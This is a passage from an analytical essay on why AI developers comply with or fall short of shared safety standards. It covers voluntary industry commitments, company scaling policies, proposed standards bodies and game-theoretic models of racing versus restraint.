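Anthropic and OpenAI each made the first decision about whether their own models complied. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle disputes over compliance before a release. An outside verdict may come after the release or not at all, and the lack of an earlier one can matter more than how clear the rule is.

Suppose the reviewer in the example examines only one developer in five and passes the rest automatically. A developer that does no safety work then loses 8 a fifth of the time, or 1.6 on average, so it will do none even if it knows that the cut-off is 5. The loss would have to be five times as large to restore the developer's original incentive. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, while investors value OpenAI at $730 billion. For companies of that size, any real deterrent probably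 comes from customers, lawsuits and the fear of an accident.

An outside judge wouldn't necessarily make developers more careful. If its decisions were too unpredictable, extra effort might not improve a developer's chances enough to be worthwhile. If it overlooked narrow misses, developers would lose their main reason to over-comply. Developers have the most reason to be cautious when in doubt if they expect to be judged, can roughly predict the verdict, and would lose a lot by falling slightly short.

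A developer would be less tempted to favour itself if it settled the meaning of an unclear rule before it had a model waiting for release. In the lawsuit experiment, people similarly read the evidence more fairly before they knew which side they were on. OpenAI clarified its rule on misalignment safeguards in the same document that announced GPT-5.3-Codex. After finding that Astra might be Critical, it announced a rewrite of its framework.

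## What shared AI safety standards require, and what developers have done

The disputes over OpenAI's framework concerned rules the company wrote for itself. Agreements that AI developers have signed together tend to be looser, and the main ones so far let each company decide how much safety is enough.

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, to share information about risks and to "invest in" protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Because the promise to invest sets no amount, almost any spending on security would fulfill it.

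At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some that had not made the 2023 promises, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. These commitments are stricter than the 2023 promises, but each company sets its own thresholds.

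Suppose five developers sign the agreement, and each decides to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 0.5% a year. If one of the five instead accepts a 1-in-100 chance, that chance rises to about 1.4%. All five keep their promises in both cases. So a developer can free ride without breaking the agreement or exploiting vague wording, by choosing a lenient threshold, stating it exactly and complying with it in full.

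### Controls that work "as intended"

President Trump signed the Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026 with one leader from each of the six companies. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Anthropic and Google were represented by their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI by its president, Greg Brockman. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text, each company must have four layers of controls and audits:

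1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are operating as intended and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
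4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives the reports.

An honest and competent audit of whether controls are operating "as intended" would show whether a company had met its own standard, but not whether that standard was high enough. Suppose one company designs its monitoring to catch 99% of dangerous requests and it catches 97%, while another designs its monitoring to catch 50% and it catches 50%. Only the second company's controls are operating as intended, although the first company is much safer.

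The audits may also differ in quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified to do them, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm to examine a narrow set of controls that the firm had helped design, and customers might mistake the favourable report for a broad endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter requirements. But the four layers do require independence without defining it.

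A company that falls short faces no penalty under the agreement. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, so the required level isn't settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the agreement "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated it as a finished achievement, as Basu describes. A company that expects tougher standards might invest early to be ready for them. Or it might hold back, in case the group later adopts whatever its members are already doing.

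In another case, the government has kept the requirements secret. Its meeting in early August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others led to a new voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing laws. Unlike vagueness, this problem would disappear if the government released the framework.

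| Agreement | Who decides how much is enough | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody in particular | No set penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, by setting its own thresholds | The company has promised not to develop or deploy the model |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Each company, by designing its own controls | No set penalty, though auditors report to the board |

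### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure compliance with any of these agreements. It turned the 2023 commitments, the oldest of the agreements, into 30 indicators and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54% and the highest was 83.3%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%.

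If free riding were the main cause of low scores, companies should do worst where most of the benefit goes to others. The result for model weights doesn't fit this well, because companies have a strong private reason to keep competitors from getting their models. Publishing a model's weaknesses brings a company much less private benefit, since rivals and outside researchers can use the information for free.

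The low score fits better with loose wording, because a commitment to "invest in" security requires so little. A simpler explanation is that Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security might disclose very little about it, because the details would help attackers, while a company that has hired outside testers has good reason to announce it. The 17% may therefore reflect undisclosed security work as much as neglect.

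Wang and colleagues also had to decide what would count as keeping each promise. Their 30 indicators are one way of making a vague text precise, which philosophers call a sharpening. Another team could have chosen stricter or more lenient indicators without misreading the commitments, and a company whose conduct was borderline might then have scored several points higher or lower. An indicator of whether a company arranges outside testing also can't measure whether the testing was enough, which the commitments left unclear.

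The gap between the top score and the average is more informative. All 16 companies agreed to nearly the same loose wording, so the wording alone can't explain why one scored 83.3% while the average was 54%. The companies differ in size, what they sell and how much they publish. They may also value safety differently, and in theory the same unclear requirement can lead a company that values the standard highly to do more and another to do nothing. The scores are consistent with that pattern, but they would look the same if big companies had more staff to write reports.

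Testing whether shared benefits or loose wording lowered the scores would require rating each commitment on both, without knowing its score, and then comparing the ratings with the scores. There are only eight commitments, and some are both loosely worded and mainly beneficial to others, so even this comparison would probably not separate the two effects. Readers also can't tell from the scores what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

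### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies give more direct evidence about free riding, because some state how the company will respond to its competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* was less specific, warning that Google's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

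A clause like OpenAI's makes sense if safety is a weakest-link good. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a disaster. If attackers would use whichever model is easiest, removing the safeguards from a second model adds nothing to the risk. But if each unguarded model creates an independent 10% chance of a disaster, a second one raises the total to 19%. The requirement to check the overall risk is meant to distinguish these cases, but OpenAI would be making that judgement itself, while it was losing customers because of its caution.

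The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a race all the way to the bottom. But if several companies had this clause, one reckless release could still allow all of them to lower their standards to just above the reckless company's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, works in the other direction. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does make three promises that depend on its rivals:

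| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
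| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could automate AI research. In the first situation, Anthropic risks little from competitors because none are close behind. In the second, Anthropic can trust the others to contribute, as players in a stag hunt must. The promises don't cover the harder case in which competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

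If a company can't tell what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic's second promise doesn't require it to go beyond its own plans. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, all of them safe, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove it. Anthropic would then have proof that all four were safe only 41% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

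If every developer adopted only the second promise, either all of them or none of them could end up being cautious. If all can make strong safety arguments, each has to keep up with the rest, but if none can, no promise takes effect and each company can truthfully say it is waiting for the others. A vague standard makes it more likely that no promise takes effect, because a developer can hardly have strong evidence that its rivals have met a requirement if nobody agrees on what would meet it.

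### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic originally promised more than this. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing, regardless of what anyone else did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026.

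Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: an unclear threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet alone.

The unclear threshold is the most relevant of these. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But its models fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

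Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic adopted the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and found that it could do so at reasonable cost. But the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same. This effect doesn't appear in the five-developer examples, where each developer decides only whether to contribute.

Cost explains more about the higher levels. Anthropic refers to a security standard called SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research institute, has judged that meeting it is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had left its own higher safety levels largely undefined. It says it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. An easy definition would have let Anthropic keep its promise to the letter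 while removing most of what outsiders thought it meant, which is a danger of leaving a level unsettled.

In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on its competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

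The argument is plausible, and it matches the models in which stopping alone leaves a company behind and just as exposed to disaster. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it. If five companies each sincerely believe this about themselves, all five will keep going. In a related criticism, theaimonitor's *The Voluntary Brake* calls Anthropic's reasoning serious but argues that it also shows a company can renegotiate a limit it controls just when the limit becomes burdensome. The new policy has one safeguard against this. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how the comparison affected its reasoning.

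### Exact numbers that didn't last

In October 2024, Anthropic removed a numerical rule from its policy about how much computing power to use when testing a model's abilities, and another requiring a sixfold safety buffer between tests. It explained that specific methods can become outdated as research develops. In its current policy, Anthropic instead asks for a "strong argument" that the danger is contained, and admits that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

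The remaining numbers can also be unclear. One of the policy's thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning progress at double the previous rate that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. If ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, progress at double that rate would multiply it by 81.

Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, even though the definition sounds exact. The July revision dealt with a case that the earlier text had left open. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, research would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but overall progress would not speed up. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress would probably continue at the same rate, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

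The company may have made these changes to loosen its rules before it reached their thresholds, or because it honestly found that the rules didn't track the danger. The change log doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that writing down a number won't keep a requirement clear if the technology changes faster than the definitions. A number is more likely to last if it measures something a company can count, such as hours of outside testing, than if it relies on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI.

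### The September statements

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four competing AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within about nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must pace its most advanced models. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that afternoon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening, but said the details needed working through.

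If developers had been reluctant to slow down only because each doubted that the others wanted to, these statements should have helped. They were less useful as promises, because none of the leaders had said how much developers should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei as suggesting that some work slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Developers could agree to that and still disagree about whether any of them had slowed down enough to meet it.

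Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were after favourable regulation or election-season publicity. That isn't a fair test of sincerity, because in a stag hunt a player who wants everyone to cooperate will still refuse to go first if it expects to be alone. A developer's sincerity is better judged by whether it takes steps that are worthwhile whatever the others do, or that make it easier for others to follow.

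Anthropic immediately took one such step by committing to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could give its rivals better evidence about its safety work, and promises like Anthropic's depend on such evidence. But hosting a few evaluators costs much less than delaying a model, so the commitment is weak evidence of how either company would behave if safety became expensive.

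Amodei also argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise less careful projects would overtake them. If the lead is six months and the delay needed for safety is equally likely to be any length up to twelve months, using the whole lead would be enough only half of the time. Even full cooperation among the American companies might therefore fail, as it might when the threshold could be beyond what five developers can reach.

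By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that these talks had begun before the statements, after Hassabis's essay in July. The Joint Commitment followed on 29 September and doesn't limit speed.

On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced several new products, including a personal assistant. That is only weak evidence of bad faith, since a company can sell products based on existing models while delaying the next one. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is some evidence of good faith. Delaying a share sale looks like a costlier signal than a statement on social media, although Basu also reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from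 private investors.

In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had brought the parties together. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as ten principles for "responsible development", negotiated over two months. "Responsible" is as vague as "robust". Nearly three months after the September statements, the companies had made more shared commitments, but neither of these two agreements defined "slower" precisely enough for one company to check whether another was complying.

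### What could explain the shortfalls

Developers may fall short of a shared standard because they are free riding, because they don't trust their rivals to contribute, because the requirement is unclear, or because the work costs more than it is worth. Any of these reasons can lead to the same behaviour today, but how developers would respond to a change in circumstances depends on which reason applies.

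| Main reason for holding back | Would it contribute if all its rivals provably did? | Would it contribute if the level became clear? | Would it contribute if it received the whole industry's benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | No, unless its own contribution was pivotal | Only if that made its contribution pivotal | Yes |
| Lack of assurance | Yes | Not until it trusted its rivals | Yes, if its own work was enough to help |
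| Unclear requirement | Not necessarily | Yes | More often than now |
| Plain cost | No | No | No |

The burden of meeting a standard is easiest to identify as the reason for noncompliance when no company can meet it. If no company can currently meet the SL5 security standard, we can't infer a developer's attitude to its rivals from its failure to do so. Below that level, the burden is harder to separate from competition. Duball describes company emails, reported by the *New York Times*, in which OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face hack. The executives may have feared losing ground to a rival, or they may just have wanted to launch a product sooner, as a company with no competitors might also want to do.

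Anthropic's ASL-3 decision shows that an unclear requirement doesn't always stop a company from taking precautions, at least when the burden is manageable. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI was cautious about one unclear question and lenient about another, where caution would have required more new work. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise when the higher levels were both unclear and very burdensome to meet. All three cases fit the idea that an unclear requirement does the most harm when contributing is burdensome. But they involve only two companies, and nobody can observe what either would have done if the same burdensome requirement had been clear.

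Telling free riding from a lack of assurance is even harder. Anthropic explains its policy as a response to what others might do, and the September statements suggest that several leaders would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. A free rider would have reason to say the same, because it gains if its rivals expect cooperation and start to contribute. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most players facing the widest range of thresholds admitted using their pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

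Anthropic's promise to match its competitors comes closest to testing whether a developer is free riding or lacks assurance about its rivals, because it commits the company to act in the one situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour. If every rival with a highly capable model could make a strong safety argument and Anthropic still refused to match them, a lack of assurance would no longer be a credible excuse. But outsiders would first have to agree on what counts as a strong argument.

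## Arrangements that could make contributing worthwhile

Anthropic has promised to match its rivals if there is strong evidence that all of them can show their models are safe, but developers don't agree on what would count as showing this. Agreeing on such questions would narrow the range of levels that might be required. Other arrangements leave the range unchanged but alter the benefit of contributing, what happens to a contribution if rivals withhold theirs, how soon rivals notice, or whether developers have a choice.

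### A common line

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum that would apply to every company and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. They started from the thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and tried to put numbers on them for three risks.

One estimate of the expected harm from hacking multiplies the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does, then compares the totals with and without AI. By its central estimate, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the $500 billion that cybercrime already costs. To bring the extra harm down to $1 billion a year, Anthropic would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

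The proposed threshold doesn't depend on these figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a fixed amount of computation, at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model had done this before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy required none for Mythos Preview, the stronger model, because it had no formal threshold for hacking. The proposed threshold would have required extra safeguards for both.

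Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt does not decide whether a model crosses the line. But with the method they chose, one success is always enough to put it there. Whether a model crosses the line therefore depends partly on luck and on how many attempts the testers make. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

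Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record to check estimates against, and no existing test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover the whole process from planning to release. They instead describe the evidence needed to set a threshold in future, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps with the hardest practical stages.

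The third line concerns AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold was progress at five times the normal rate for several months, and Anthropic's was double the normal rate for a year. If "several" means three, each amounts to one extra year of normal progress. Anterola and colleagues adopt the fivefold threshold for everyone, and calculate that Mythos Preview, at about 2.7 times the normal rate, did not cross it. But a company that kept up that rate for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold, and could continue indefinitely without crossing the shared one.

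A company could also stay under this line by choosing its release dates. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of 16.4 points a year on an index of AI capabilities, so a gain of 30 points in 120 days is 5.6 times the trend. If the company waited another month to release the model, the same gain would be 4.5 times the trend, even though its staff could have been using the model during that month. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that outside auditors may need to examine models before release.

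All three lines concern when extra safeguards become necessary. Only the 1.5% figure concerns how strong those safeguards have to be, and it is among the least certain because it rests on the authors' own assumptions about attacks and about how far access restrictions reduce misuse. Agreement on the lines would make it easier for developers to see when a rival should be contributing. It would do much less to narrow the range of contributions that might be enough, and self-interested developers won't respond to a narrower range unless it falls below the critical width.

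### Someone to give the verdict

A standards body could settle borderline cases without first defining "robust". In July 2026, Hassabis proposed one for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

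At first, companies would volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually keep some of them secret so companies couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough.

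A developer facing such a body would only have to work out whether it would pass. The developer could learn its odds from earlier verdicts, as with a secret pass mark, though frequent updates would make this harder.

The idea won support from people who seldom agree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk considered it a good starting point, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei, Altman and Hassabis as broadly agreeing on outside testing and a body that certifies compliance. The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create such a body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

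FINRA's own record is a reason for caution. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, while an outside consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the reviews compulsory.

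In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes making membership compulsory from the start. Every leading developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a government agency would have the final say. Minor changes to tests could take effect at once, but the agency could reverse them later. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000 or more, which would make them easier to watch but give each one more influence over the rules.

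He also discusses a scheme in which companies join private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits. If a body lost its government approval because of one member's failure, every member would lose the protection. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, but the protection would become a weakest-link good. A company that expected another member's carelessness to end the protection would have little reason to be careful in order to keep it.

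### What an exact line can cost

A clear requirement can reduce effort. In the earlier example of the outside reviewer, the developer did 7 units of work when the cut-off could be anywhere from 3 to 7, but only 5 when it knew the cut-off was 5. It had done the extra 2 units in case the cut-off was higher than 5, and it had no reason to do them once it knew the cut-off.

The announced threshold may also be wrong. In the example with five developers, the true threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5. Suppose a standards body announces that three contributions are enough, and everyone believes it and agrees on who will make them.

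| Value of success to each developer | Contributors before the announcement | Contributors after it | Chance of truly being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Rises from 0% to 60% |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | Falls from 100% to 60% |

The same announcement rescues the first group and endangers the second, so a regulator would need to know what developers would do without an official line to judge whether one would help. The announcement also works only because developers believe it. If they knew that the body issuing it had guessed, the announcement would not change their incentives unless that body could reward or punish them.

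Setting the line at five would be safe wherever the true threshold lay, but every developer would have to comply, and any one that refused could make the others' efforts look pointless. A line based on what companies already accept, like the fivefold rule for AI research, is more likely to be too lenient. Anterola and colleagues would let companies adopt stricter limits, but their proposal includes no reward for doing so.

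### Paying for each step

In the five-developer example, an outside reward of 0.5 per contribution would have the same effect as a private return of 0.5, and whoever paid it wouldn't need to know the threshold. If the standard is worth 3 to each developer and the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the five rewards would total 2.5, and the developers' total payoff, excluding the rewards, would rise from 0 to 10.

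When each contributor also loses 0.8 in business to its rivals, the reward has to be above 1.2. It could take the form of lower insurance premiums, faster government approval or preference in public contracts.

Penalties can come in degrees too. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues suggest a series of levels, from a model that can carry out a multi-step attack to one that can break into well-defended targets by itself. A company could owe more safeguards at each level, so a dispute about one borderline result would affect only some of the safeguards it owed.

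Graded rewards are difficult to set because effort is hard to measure. A developer rewarded for every hour of testing would run the cheapest tests it could find. Paying for results, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks, would be harder to exploit, but it would direct money towards failures that are common enough to measure. Graded rewards also remove the large penalty for a narrow miss, and that penalty sometimes leads developers to do more than a rule requires.

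### Pledges that bind only if others join

Developers could instead promise to contribute only if enough others promise too. Economists call this an assurance contract. It protects contributors as a refund would, because nobody has to start the work until the required number have signed.

An assurance contract can help even when nobody knows how much safety is enough. In this example, the value of success is still 3 and the possible thresholds are still 1 to 5, so nobody contributes without a contract. The next table shows what happens if exactly the required number of developers sign.

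| Signatures needed | Chance of meeting the standard | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.0 | – |

In every row, signatories do better than the 0 they would get without a deal. If one of them refused to sign, the contract would lapse, so each signature is pivotal even though each contribution has only a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. The contract makes each party's decision depend on a known number of signatures rather than an unknown threshold.

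When developers compete for customers, a contract between two of them leaves each 0.4 worse off, so at least three have to sign for it to be worthwhile. Outsiders do even better than before, because they pick up the signatories' customers. Requiring all five developers to sign would leave nobody outside, but it would let the most reluctant one block the contract.

If companies sign a contract that requires "robust" testing and one of them does 400 hours, the others can't tell whether it has complied. Each can then call it a breach or overlook it, depending on whether it wants to leave the contract. A contract that specified the number of hours would avoid this dispute.

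OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter gives no measurable test of which projects qualify or when one is close. A rival could therefore believe it had met the condition while OpenAI disagreed.

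### The freedom to refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models conditional promises with a penalty for breaking them. In the model, pairs of teams race for a large prize. Safety precautions cost money and slow a team down. A team that skips them moves *s* times as fast as one that takes them, but it may lose everything in a disaster. The faster team takes the prize, and equally fast teams share it. Over time, teams copy strategies that have done well.

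If the race is short and the prize is large, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is an unsafe team's speed relative to a safe team's. But safe behaviour spreads through imitation only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a safe team loses to an unsafe one that escapes disaster. If unsafe teams are 50% faster, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, teams would be better off if all were safe, but they tend to become unsafe.

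Punishing every unsafe team helps in that middle zone, but below 33% it can deter risk-taking that would leave both teams better off. A regulator would need to know how large the risk is to punish in the right cases, and early in a technology's development it usually doesn't.

Han and colleagues avoid this problem by letting teams choose whether to promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team then breaks its promise, its partner or an outside institution slows that team down, while teams that openly refuse to promise are not punished. Teams that keep their promises protect themselves by being unsafe whenever a partner won't commit.

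In the model, open refusal is the most common strategy when the risk is low. At intermediate risks, teams that promise safety and punish cheats become the most common, and at high risks most teams are safe without promising anything. Nobody has to work out in advance which level of risk the industry faces. The arrangement works best when punishing a cheat barely slows the punisher. If it slows both equally, some teams survive by making promises and breaking them.

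The freedom to refuse is much less attractive when a disaster would hit everyone. In this model, a disaster destroys only the winnings of the team that took the risk. If a refusal could ruin the whole industry, the least careful company would set the risk for those that had promised. Teams in the model can also see whether a partner was safe, so they have no borderline cases to argue about.

### Keeping pace with a rival

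Restraint can be worthwhile without a formal promise if companies expect to keep responding to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two-firm model in which the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate, gives exact conditions for this. Each firm can choose any speed from a pause to full speed, and at full speed its capability grows faster than the safe level rises. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the safe level. A firm's profits rise as its own capability grows and fall, by a smaller amount, as its rival's grows.

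Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow by roughly 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both stay level with the threshold. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the leader is above the threshold.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What is stable | Reason |
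|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | The extra growth is worth more to both firms than the risk costs them |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | A firm will hold back if its rival does, but not if its rival always races |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | A leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival always races |

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety as a share of full speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%, because holding back would sacrifice less growth.

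Only the middle row resembles a stag hunt. In the first row, both firms would rather race, though the public might strongly disagree, so neither is free riding on the other. In the last row, a leader can reduce the danger alone because its own capability determines the risk until its rival catches up.

Restraint also has to begin early enough. Two equally advanced firms that are slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, the pause would be so long and dangerous that they keep racing instead.

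Hidden capabilities weaken restraint more the longer they stay hidden. Suppose a rival can see an AI system only when it is released, six months after its developer builds it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. If the yearly risk is 7% and firms discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing can survive a delay of up to 4.7 years under the model's formula. At a risk of 5.5%, close to the lower boundary, the limit is about one year.

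The AI industry moves faster than this example. If every rate in it were ten times as high, the first limit would be less than six months and the second about five weeks. Independent evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. They would be unnecessary for this purpose above the upper boundary, because firms would hold back no matter how long the delay was.

Both firms in the model always know where the threshold is, so each can tell whether the other is keeping pace with it. Real developers might disagree about where it is, so one could believe it was holding back while the other saw a breach. In the model, firms may hold back because any breach would set off a permanent race. If the threshold is unclear, developers who carried out that threat could start a race by mistake. They might do better to agree on a speed, which they can observe more easily, though they could still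 choose one that was too fast.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry offers a rough comparison for a shared AI safety standard without penalties. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. In its early years, the programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it. In a 2000 study, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

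That is consistent with free riding, since a member could share the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. But companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways, so it isn't proof.

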